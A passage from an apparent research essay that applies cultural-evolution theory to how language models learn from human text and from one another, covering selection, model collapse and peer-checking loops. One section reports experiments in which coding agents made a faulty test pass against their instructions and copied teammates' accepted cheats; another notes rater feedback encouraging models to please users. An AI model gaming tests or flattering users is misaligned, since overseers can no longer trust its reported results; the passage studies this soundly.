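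The balance of denoising, selection and combination could also vary by subject. A model's spelling is probably a clear case of denoising, since most writers spell most words correctly and misspell them in different ways. Its medical answers may depend more on selection. The experiments support combination as a possible explanation for answers that join two specialisms, but so far only in small models or in models that had help from written reasoning or earlier examples of combining. When a frontier model gives such an answer, an auditor can't tell from these results alone whether it combined the specialists' knowledge or learned the answer from a document in which somebody had already done so.

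## Comparing the ratchet with language model training, step by step

In the experiments with invented experts, training alone produced the gains, because the sources had never learned from one another. A real corpus comes from people who had. Mesoudi and Thornton's four core criteria help to separate what that history of shared learning contributed from what training adds, because the history meets all four and pretraining does not.

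### The four criteria applied to pretraining

The first criterion is that somebody produces a new or modified behaviour. Pretraining can lead to novelty, although nobody aims at it. Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) describes a language model as a probability model of text that treats different-looking contexts as similar. This smoothing lets a model sensibly continue a prompt that nobody has written before. Mesoudi and Thornton accept random copying errors as a source of variation, so a novel sentence should qualify too. But pretraining doesn't keep a model's improvements on its training text. If an author wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model expected "Canberra", pretraining treats "Canberra" as the error and makes the model more likely to predict "Sydney".

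Pretraining fits the second criterion, social learning, much better. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, define social learning as learning influenced by observing another individual or that individual's products, and text is such a product. A stricter reading is possible, since Mesoudi and Thornton deny that a chain of baboons met this criterion, on the grounds that each animal saw patterns derived from its predecessor's choices but had no direct opportunity to learn from the predecessor. A model never meets the writers it learns from, but neither do most people who learn from books, so the strict reading would also exclude a good deal of human culture.

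The third criterion is improvement. Mesoudi and Thornton mean improvement on whatever the individuals concerned want from the behaviour, such as a sharper blade or a more attractive design. Pretraining improves a model on one measure, how well it predicts the text, and few authors wrote with the goal of being predictable. Shalizi writes that the fitting process "strives to reproduce the distribution of text in the training corpus". A model that reproduced this distribution perfectly could still be no better than average at chess or law.

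The fourth criterion is repetition, and a training run is only one step. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that frontier models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals. A new model also usually starts from random parameters, so it inherits from its predecessor only through text that the predecessor helped to write, or through what the developers learned from building that predecessor.

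Developers do have a ratchet of their own, since they keep the training methods that worked, copy them from one another and improve them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats people's choices among AI algorithms as an evolutionary process in which human preferences shape how machines behave. This ratchet explains why models get better from year to year, but people do the selecting and remember the results.

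Pretraining is therefore best understood as a single transmission from very many sources to one learner. The ratchet had already shaped what those sources had to transmit. The sources also record how people combine ideas. Mesoudi and Thornton cite a study by Youn and colleagues, which found that the share of patents combining two or more earlier ones has grown since 1870. A model trained on such documents learns from many finished combinations as well as their parts.

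### Learning from many sources without choosing among them

Two results from earlier sections are nearly the same. In Henrich's model without selective copying, mean skill changes by $-\alpha + 0.577\beta$ each generation, however many people there are. In Zhang and colleagues' proof, a perfect imitator at temperature one scores the average of its sources, however many sources there are.

Both results follow from the fact that a randomly chosen teacher is, on average, as skilled as the average teacher. They differ only in the copying loss, which Henrich subtracts and which Zhang and colleagues' idealized imitator avoids. The number of authors therefore can't explain why a model would outperform them.

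Selection changes both results in different ways. Henrich's learners copy the most skilled person they can find. An imitative model sampled at low temperature outputs the most common answer, which is closer to what anthropologists call conformity. Conformity eliminated the effect of population size on skill in Vaesen's simulations, but following the most common answer produced large gains in the experiments with chess games and invented experts.

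The difference probably lies in how mistakes are distributed. Wrong answers to a quiz are often scattered, as denoising requires. In a craft, however, most people's work clusters around an ordinary standard, and the best work is rare. Suppose nine villagers make similar fishhooks that each hold a three-kilogram fish, and a tenth makes one that holds ten kilograms. A vote would choose the weaker hook. Low temperature can remove scattered mistakes from a technique that many people know, but it can't pick out a technique that only a few have mastered. Something else has to favour that technique, either in the corpus or in later training.

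### Where selection enters

Selection can enter at several stages, and what each stage rewards affects what an auditor should expect.

| Stage | Who or what selects | What the selection mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, copying and preserving text | Authors, editors, readers and archivists | Truth and usefulness in some fields, popularity in others |
| Experts writing about their own subjects | The authors themselves | Interest and confidence, which often go with knowledge |
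| Filtering the training data | Developers | Resemblance to text they consider good |
| Sampling at low temperature | Software | Agreement among sources |
| Training on human ratings | Paid raters and users | Approval |
| Training on checked answers | A program | Correctness, so far as the program can test it |

*Points at which better variants may gain an advantage over worse ones.*

The earliest selection took place before anyone built a language model. It favours truth where mistakes have visible consequences. Engineers abandon a formula if bridges designed with it fall down, and programmers stop recommending code that doesn't run. Elsewhere, readers have little evidence to judge by. In Thompson and colleagues' sorting experiment, populations that couldn't see scores settled on the method that was easiest to pass on, and something similar must happen to a lot of written advice. In *Large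 language models are cultural technologies*, Farrell (2025) describes a school of thought he calls interactionism, according to which cultural objects persist when they fit how human minds interpret the world. A false but memorable story can thrive under this kind of selection.

Experts' choice of what to write about favours true claims only if people write more about what they know, a condition that Abreu and colleagues identified. Nobody checks whether this condition holds when collecting a corpus.

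The filters that developers apply to training text don't directly test its accuracy. OpenAI built the training corpus for GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, which is a measure of popularity. Other filters look for text that resembles an encyclopedia or a textbook. These probably raise the average quality, because careful writers tend to be careful about facts too, but they don't distinguish true statements from equally well-edited mistakes. Developers also usually remove duplicate pages, which weakens selection by popularity because a page that a thousand websites copied no longer counts a thousand times.

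Developers use human ratings to change the model's output so that it no longer matches the corpus, which Shalizi calls tilting the distribution. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the model to a student who produces several solutions and the raters to teachers who choose the best. Raters can favour true answers if they know the subject or look things up, but Brinkmann and colleagues warn that attention to human feedback may create pressure to please. Language models already tended to repeat users' stated views after training on human text alone. People may also prefer a story that suits their intuitions to one that is correct, and raters who can't judge a proof can still judge whether it sounds confident.

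Only training on checked answers selects directly for correctness, and it works only where a program can check the answers. It resembles the Lille students' work on their wheels, because a failed attempt fails regardless of anyone's opinion of it. Even then, the program may test the wrong thing. For example, it may check only the final number, so an answer reached by faulty reasoning can pass.

Selection can work without inherited knowledge when results are easy to check reliably. Brinkmann and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from a blank slate and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It rediscovered strategies that human players had developed, then surpassed them. No human had this ability, and cumulative culture contributed only the rules and the people who built the program. The ratchet is therefore not the only possible source of superhuman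 skill. But this kind of selection needs a clear result like the winner of a Go game, and there is no comparable score for a legal opinion or a history of the Crusades.

For an auditor, this suggests a model is most likely to exceed its corpus in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In subjects where raters selected the answers, training favoured persuasive ones, so a persuasive answer is weaker evidence of ability.

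### Whether a model has a bottleneck

Kirby and colleagues' invented languages became regular because each participant saw only about half the words. A language model seems to face no such limit. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 70 years takes in about 770 million words. A corpus of ten trillion words would take about 13,000 such lifetimes to read.

However, the words aren't equivalent. In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) point out that people learn language through interaction, with sights, sounds and gestures as well as words, while models rely on vastly more text. They conclude that even where a model's output resembles human language, the model doesn't arrive at it the way people do. A child who asks "what's that?" can learn from one reply something a model might need many sentences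 to learn.

A model may still have a bottleneck in what it can retain. A model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte. Ten trillion words of English take up about 60 terabytes, and would need 7.5 terabytes even if a very good compression program shrank them to an eighth of their size. The model therefore can't hold the whole corpus word for word.

How well a language model retains something depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. Farrell and Shalizi explain that training a statistical model for good average performance makes it worse in rare situations in exchange for making it better in common ones, and that the model may give no sign when it reaches a rare one. In Henrich's model, by contrast, a shrinking population loses whatever is hardest to copy. A difficult technique that thousands of web pages explain should survive pretraining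 better than an easy one described in a single parish newsletter. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that when a model edits the writing of communities with little text online, it may gradually remove what is distinctive about that writing.

A limit on memory can also lead a learner to store a rule instead of a list, and Brinkmann and colleagues note that people can often learn the rule where they couldn't learn the list. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that such a limit makes smaller models rely more on rules. Karmim and colleagues' smaller models were no better than their larger ones at learning a general method of combining facts, though a test designed to exceed the models' capacity might give a different result.

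The bigger difference from the human case is that pretraining has only one pass through the bottleneck, whereas Kirby and colleagues' languages needed several generations to become regular. A single pass mainly loses information. But natural languages had already been through thousands of generations of learners with limited time and memory before any model was trained on them. If those learners made languages regular, models benefit from that regularity without having faced the same limits.

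Small losses matter more when knowledge is passed on repeatedly. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) reports that a difference of a fraction of a bit in how much learners can communicate may determine whether knowledge accumulates over generations or reaches a plateau. Accumulation takes more than one generation, so this threshold matters only when models learn from other models.

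### What the text leaves out

A model can't inherit what people never wrote down, such as manual skill. A written account could list all 14 steps of making the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego without conveying how a shaft feels when it is straight enough. An apprentice would learn that by standing next to somebody and trying.

Text does, however, show unspoken skill at writing. Shalizi notes that even people deeply immersed in a tradition may not consciously articulate many of its formulas, and that newcomers usually absorb them by reading widely and trying to produce similar work. A model can learn from such reading what a convincing grant application looks like, even if no successful applicant has ever explained it. Omissions from text therefore matter most for skills that produce something other than text.

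Failed attempts are also missing from much of the record. Researchers publish methods that worked more often than methods that failed, and a cookbook gives only the final recipe. The students in Lille could compare two wheels because they received the speed of each, but a reader of finished papers often sees one design and doesn't learn how similar designs performed. Software may be an exception, because programmers leave behind error reports and successive versions of the same program. Training on checked answers can partly replace the missing record, since the model produces failed attempts of its own and the checker marks them as failures.

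Text can also omit the reason a practice survived, sometimes because nobody ever knew it. Communities that detoxified manioc by tradition couldn't have written down what every step was for. Without the reasons, a reader can't tell which steps are necessary. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) discusses the human response to this problem, overimitation, in which children and adults copy every detail of a complicated action, including details that have no effect. This can keep transmission faithful even when nobody knows which details matter.

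### The view that models are cultural technologies

If pretraining is transmission, perhaps models should be classed with books and libraries. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue against thinking of large models as intelligent agents in the making. They compare models to writing and print, which let people use information others have accumulated, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganize that information. A price summarizes what many producers and buyers know, and a buyer can act on it without understanding how the product was made. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

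Shalizi, one of the article's four authors, illustrates the point with a passage by the historian Jacques Barzun about the alphabet, which millions of people learn though they could never have invented it. Shalizi expects large models to offer the same kind of benefit by giving access to "stored and accumulated intellect" rather than creative intelligence. This is very close to saying that the ratchet explains what models can do.

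The comparison with markets complicates that conclusion, because a market price can reflect a shortage that no single trader knows about, whereas a library contains only what its authors wrote. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things beyond the reach of individual minds. In April 2025 he was unsure whether cultural traditions did too, and had no idea what such feats by large models might be. Farrell and colleagues go further in one passage, suggesting that models could find patterns in human knowledge that are "invisible to any particular human". Calling a model a technology therefore doesn't imply a limit on what it can do, and an auditor who is reassured by the label has misread the argument.

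Yiu and colleagues make a stronger claim that is easier to test. They distinguish imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, from innovation, which requires contact with a world where the learner can turn out to be wrong. Imitation allows some novelty, since somebody who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. But they argue that nothing in pretraining is designed to find out what is true.

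In one of their experiments, participants had to draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler (which people associate with a compass), a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. GPT-4 chose it 76% of the time, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 9%. When asked instead which object went best with the compass, GPT-4 scored 83%, close to the adults' 85%.

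The scores are now old, but one OpenAI model did much better than the other, which shouldn't happen if learning from text imposed a fixed limit on this kind of problem. Yiu and colleagues could reply that GPT-4 wasn't trained on text alone. They say it is unclear whether its advantage came from images or from human feedback, and they call the feedback process opaque.

They also gave models written descriptions of a toy machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them, while the models failed to infer the rule from the children's observations. The models sometimes cited the team's published articles about the machine, so even a correct answer might have shown only that the solution was in the training data.

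Farrell points out that others who see language models as cultural technologies reject the emphasis on contact with the world. Leif Weatherby, for example, holds that language is a system whose most important properties don't depend on what it describes. On that view, a model could make a lot of progress by working within the system. This seems more promising for mathematics than for chemistry, where an experiment can contradict a well-formed sentence.

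### Testing the claim that models only transmit

Mathematics also provides a clean test of whether models only transmit existing knowledge, because a correct solution to an open problem can't have been in the corpus. Early results were consistent with that view. A mathematician interviewed in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* reported that models completely solved two of ten problems, and that these were close to problems already solved in the literature. Results had improved by August 2026. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that language models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens. Current systems therefore do more than pass on what people already know.

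A narrower objection is that models recombine ideas without developing new ones. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that AI had not yet built a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The essay predates the proofs that AI systems produced in autumn 2026, at least one of which relies on a construction new to its field. A new construction is less than a new theory, so the distinction between recombining ideas and developing them may still be useful, but it no longer supports a general claim that models only rearrange what is known.

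Recombining existing ideas may also produce more than the objection assumes. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews work in which researchers mapped a scientific community's publications and predicted which papers would appear as "twins", nearly simultaneous discoveries by people working independently. If the existing literature partly determines the next discovery, a model that has learned the literature may be able to make it too. Some discoveries would then follow fairly directly from the ratchet, whether a person or a model makes them.

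Yiu and colleagues' account of imitation itself could still be right, because finished systems have also been through post-training, where an answer checker can prove a model wrong much as the world can. They had already said that systems trained by reinforcement learning might come closer to seeking truth, although the ones they tested were still very limited. Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not acquire such abilities, but thought that existing systems were very far from doing so. The results of 2026 are evidence against that estimate of the distance, but they don't show how much a model could discover from pretraining alone.

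James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article, still calls AI a cultural and social technology, but with Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan he now describes the same model as both an instrument for reading culture and "a new actor rewriting it". They admit some tension between these descriptions. Brinkmann and colleagues took a similar view in 2023, arguing that machines affect cultural variation, transmission and selection all at once. At the time, they contrasted AlphaGo, which could innovate through trial and error, with language models, which mainly reproduced what people had written. Training language models on checked answers has since made that contrast much less sharp.

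Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, since a program can check a proof without a physical experiment. Type II accumulation, which Derex also discusses in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2022), requires more because it depends on exploiting new phenomena. A model could find a new use for phenomena that people have already described, but a scientist or a machine with access to a laboratory would have to run an experiment to exploit one that nobody has described.

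### Whether people keep what machines discover

A discovery becomes part of a ratchet only if others keep it and build on it. The history of Go suggests that they can do so without the explanations that Millière and Buckner require of a model. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the quality of human players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo did not explain its moves, but players studied them and then developed moves that differed both from AlphaGo's and from those of earlier human players.

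*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) also found that people can learn a machine's strategy without the machine explaining it. The experiment used groups of eight people over five generations and compared 15 human-only populations with 15 in which three machines took part in the first generation. The machines' influence continued after they left when they had found a strategy that people usually miss but can easily learn and pass on.

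Collas would probably not be satisfied with this, because he argues that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. If he is right, a correct proof that no mathematician can follow adds little to the subject. Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria don't require understanding, and a later proof can use a checked theorem as a step without anyone understanding why it holds. But people who use a theorem this way would find it hard to adapt the method to a new problem.

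People may be unable to learn some discoveries at all. The researchers who ran the experiment expect that these could leave people reliant on machines. The improvement would then last only as long as the machines did, and the next generation of people would be no more skilled than the one before.

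## Experiments in which models learn from models

A discovery that people can't learn could still last if other models can learn it. In ordinary pretraining, models learn from other models mostly by accident, when one model's output ends up on the web and then in a later corpus. In the experiments below, researchers deliberately gave each model the output of earlier ones.

Experiments in which models learn from models are the closest available test of the claim that training is itself a turn of the ratchet. They include the repetition that a single training run lacks, and researchers can switch selection on or off, which nobody can do with the history of human writing.

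### Copying without selection

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when nobody selects which outputs the next model learns from. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate a continuation of each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on.

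Training on real articles lowered the model's perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. In the generations that learned only from generated text, it was 20 to 28 points higher. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

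Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration model collapse. It starts with rare cases, for a simple statistical reason. Suppose one passage in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If the next model learns from a million generated passages, the probability that none of them mentions the fact is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10^6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 0.37$$

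Once a fact is lost, no later model in the chain can recover it from earlier models' output. A fact that appears in one passage out of a thousand lasts far longer than a rarer one, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that if the chain continues forever, only one output will remain, even when every model fits its data perfectly. Small human populations lose traits through the same kind of chance in the model by Lehmann, Aoki and Feldman.

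Real models also misfit their data, and these errors accumulate too. Later generations produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated. The software searched for likely continuations instead of sampling from the learned probabilities, which probably sped up the loss.

### Keeping human text in the mix

Models degrade much less if some human text remains in the training data. When Shumailov and colleagues added a random tenth of the original articles to each generation's data, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse if each generation's output was added to the existing data instead of replacing it. The web is closer to this, since old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear.

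Later work is less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on such a growing mixture still ends up worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that lasting stability may require fresh human data in every generation, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

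These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" in different senses. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) notes at least eight. Some researchers mean that errors grow without limit from one generation to the next, and others mean that more data no longer helps. A chain that keeps its human text can avoid the first problem and still have the second. Keeping the human text therefore stops the chain from slipping back, as a ratchet must, but doesn't produce improvements.

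### Where repeated rewriting leads

Models can also pass text along without retraining. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and asked it to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text. They gave the result to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 steps. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, using 20 starting texts and five chains for each combination.

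At every step, software measured the text's toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty. The difficulty score estimates how many years of education a reader needs. To find out where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its starting value. If the line has intercept $I$ and slope $s$, the texts are drifting towards an attractor with

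$$\text{position} = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1 - s$$

Suppose a text that starts at 8 years of education ends at 13, and one that starts at 20 ends at 15. The slope is 1/6 and the intercept is about 11.7, so the attractor is at 14, and a text that starts there would stay there. The attractor's strength is 0.83, because the gap between the two texts shrinks by 83%, from 12 years to 2.

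Every combination of model, task and measure had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, falling almost to zero within a few steps. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, presumably because rephrasing leaves less room for change. Models also drifted in different directions. For example, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

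A model's first response didn't reliably predict where its chain would end. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after one step, but much more toxic after nine. An auditor who tested only single responses would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for any use in which they rework their own output.

The attractors partly reflect earlier selection. When Perez and colleagues compared two models with their pretrained versions, post-training appeared to have strengthened the pull towards low toxicity and raised the attractor for difficulty. Repetition can therefore magnify a preference that is barely noticeable in a single response. But these chains could not have shown a ratchet, because the researchers measured style instead of skill and nobody selected the better versions.

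### Switching selection on

Guo and colleagues compared chains with and without selection, using two open seven-billion-parameter models. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages. The next model started from the same pretrained model and learned from some or all of them, so only text passed between generations. Depending on the chain, it learned from all the passages, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The larger model judged whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary kept its meaning.

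One of the main measures was whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures, as when two sentences about different gifts both name the giver first and the recipient last. Human text scored 0.43 and the starting text 0.41. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The random filter made no clear difference, and the final score was 0.33. With the quality filter, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations.

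Kirby and colleagues found something similar with invented languages, which became regular but lost most of their words unless something favoured words that distinguished the pictures. Learning from less text did not help the models either. They needed a filter that favoured passages with recoverable content.

The unfiltered chains lost rare patterns first, as the statistical argument predicts. They kept 32% of the original variety among the rarest quarter of sentence patterns and 88% among the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions disappeared early. By the third generation the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung", though "went" mostly survived to the end.

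The quality filter reduced these losses but didn't prevent them. Irregular verb forms declined by 15% with the filter and by 43% without it. Selection that protects the features it tests for can still let others disappear. For example, a passage that contains "wringed" is still easy to understand, so a filter that tests for understanding is unlikely to reject it.

The filtered chains did not keep improving either. Their score peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and then fell slightly. The model that chose the passages was also larger than the models that wrote them, so it brought in knowledge from outside the chain. An evaluator from another model family gave a similar result, so the filter probably did not just favour text resembling its own.

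Structure may sometimes survive without selection. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of learners can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. But the theory covers only simplified networks and has not yet been extended to the kind used in language models.

### A ratchet among small models

Zhuang designed a training loop, called POLIS, to include every part of the ratchet. A group of small models, with between one and four billion parameters, went repeatedly through the following steps:

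1. A generator produces problems at about the level the models can manage.
2. Each model writes its own solutions.
3. The other models check every solution, and the loop discards it unless all of them approve.
4. The models rank the approved solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best enter a shared memory.
5. After 1,024 approved solutions have accumulated, the models train on them.

Zhuang measured the results on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (competition mathematics), AIME24 (a harder competition) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Zhuang also tested six ways a model can improve without a group.

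| Model | Before training | Best method without a group | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

*Average score on the four benchmarks, in percent.*

The models gained 13.3 points on average when they learned in a group. The best methods without a group gained 8.9, so about two thirds of the improvement was available without social learning. Still, every model improved more with the group. Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini also finished above the starting score of Gemma3, the strongest member and so the best teacher available at the outset.

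The gains were uneven. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so even the largest improvement on it, from 3.8% to 7.5%, amounts to about one more problem solved.

Zhuang then removed one part of the loop at a time. The complete loop averaged 54.8%. The average fell to 45.5% without retraining, 47.8% without the ranking and 49.6% without the shared memory. Without peer checking it fell to 37.8%, below the 41.5% the models averaged before the experiment, apparently because the loop had spread mistakes and trained the models on them. Removing any other part lowered the average by about two points or less.

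This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that a ratchet among models depends on selection. It also agrees with Henrich's model, in which skill declines if learners can't tell good teachers from bad ones, however many learners there are.

Peer checking works only to the extent that the checkers make different mistakes. If three peers each wrongly approve one faulty solution in five and their errors are independent, all three approve a faulty solution 0.8% of the time. If they share the same misconceptions, all three approve it 20% of the time. This may be why mixed groups in Zhuang's experiment improved faster than groups of similar models and reached a higher plateau.

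POLIS appears to meet Mesoudi and Thornton's four core criteria, since the models produce new solutions, learn from each other's solutions, improve, and repeat the process. But like the homing pigeons, they got better at a task that someone else had set, and their improvement levelled off.

### When the check rewards cheating

Selection spreads whatever passes the check, whether or not anyone wanted it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, demonstrated this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a language model session that could read files, write code and run tests.

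Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. Under the instructions, agents could not write code specially for the tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

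When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. No one had to plant the first cheat, because a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. They did so mostly because they had read in the team instructions that code passing the tests would count as accepted.

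In Thompson and colleagues' sorting experiment, visible scores helped people find and spread a better method. Here, the "accepted" label helped models find and spread a worse method, because it showed only that code had passed.

A more accurate label, which added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two compatible explanations. Agents seem to treat an accepted label as permission, and they can learn from any visible cheat, even a rejected one, how to pass a test that honest code fails.

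Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. When the record showed one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But once the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which nobody labelled any submission as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

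The habit of cheating lasted mainly within a conversation. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. Fresh agents who had only their predecessor's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. The models' parameters never changed, so the cheat had little means of persisting. A loop like POLIS, which trains models on accepted work, might make a cheat permanent if its check were faulty, though Vaid leaves that question open.

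Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Behavior can also differ greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the main finding matters for any audit of models that work in teams, because a model that seldom cheats alone may cheat almost every time after seeing a teammate succeed that way. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work.

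### Whether human culture loses variety too

People now write with the help of models, so the narrowing seen in chains of models could also reach human culture. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that this is already happening. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, and these models favour common ways of writing and thinking. The text people write with them then enters the training data for later models.

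Most of the evidence they review comes from short studies. When models polished news articles, Reddit posts and personal essays, the texts became more alike in complexity, and it became harder to predict an author's age, gender or politics from them. In experiments on creative ideas, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas in greater detail, but different people's ideas resembled one another more. People who wrote about social media with a model deliberately biased towards one opinion moved towards that opinion.

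Books and search engines also spread the same ideas widely. Sourati and colleagues reply that a reader has to work through an idea and adapt it, whereas a model can supply a finished argument.

In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had groups of ten language model agents pass stories around for ten generations. The stories grew more alike, and did so fastest when every agent read all the others' stories. The results are preliminary, but they fit the experiments in which partly connected groups of people outperformed fully connected ones.

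Less variety isn't always harmful. Sourati and colleagues accept that some standardization makes it easier to communicate and coordinate, and that models especially help less experienced writers. They also acknowledge that nobody has tracked the long-term effects on people's thinking. In Go, people who studied a machine's play went on to develop moves of their own, so learning from a model doesn't have to make people more alike.

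Whether the loss of variety would slow the ratchet depends on how people use the models. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extend Henrich's model to examine this. They assume that AI reduces both the typical loss in copying, $\alpha$, and the spread of results, $\beta$. In one comparison, they reduce $\alpha$ by 20% and $\beta$ by 5% for people who take advice from AI but do the work themselves, and reduce both by 50% for people who let AI do most of the work. The table applies these figures to the easier skill from the Tasmanian example, with 1,000 learners.

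| Use of AI | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | How far the average learner falls short of the teacher | Change in mean skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 6.4 | +0.5 |
| For advice | 5.6 | 0.95 | 5.1 | +1.5 |
| To do most of the work | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | +0.2 |

*Calculated from Henrich's formula, assuming that everybody in the group uses AI in the same way.*

Individual learners do best by letting AI do the work, because they then fall least short of the teacher. But if everybody does this, the group improves only half as fast as it would without AI, because so few learners surpass the best person of the previous generation. In Zhong and colleagues' own simulations, groups that relied heavily on AI led at first, but groups that used it for advice overtook them after 18 generations. Heavy reliance still spread through the whole population unless people mostly copied the AI habits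 of their own group.

The percentages are assumptions, and the conclusion depends on them. If advice reduced $\beta$ by 20% instead of 5%, mean skill would rise by 0.4 per generation, slightly less than without AI. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support. The model also leaves out discoveries that AI systems make themselves, which could add more variety than their users lose.

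A loss of variety would also weaken skill denoising in later models. If a million people accept the same wrong suggestion from a chatbot, that error is counted a million times in the next training corpus.

### New skills or better use of old ones

All the language models in these experiments had first learned from human text, which makes their improvement hard to interpret. The POLIS models may have acquired new methods from one another, or they may have learned to use what they already knew from pretraining more reliably. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, training on checked answers improved the choice between known strategies without adding new ones. Researchers could test this by giving the original models thousands of attempts at each problem that the later ones solve. If the original models never succeeded, the skill would probably have come from the loop. Zhuang doesn't report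 such a comparison.

The experiments also retrained only small models, with at most about seven billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger ones. A larger model might preserve more rare cases or check other models' outputs more accurately, and either would change how long improvement lasts. Developers of frontier models can select outputs far more carefully than a random sample or a simple filter does, but outsiders can't turn that selection off to measure its effect.

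Zhuang chose mathematics partly because it has a clear standard of correctness. Models that check one another's legal arguments or historical interpretations would have no such standard, and might agree on whatever sounded most convincing. None of these experiments tested whether skill could accumulate without such a standard.

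## What deployed models do that no author could

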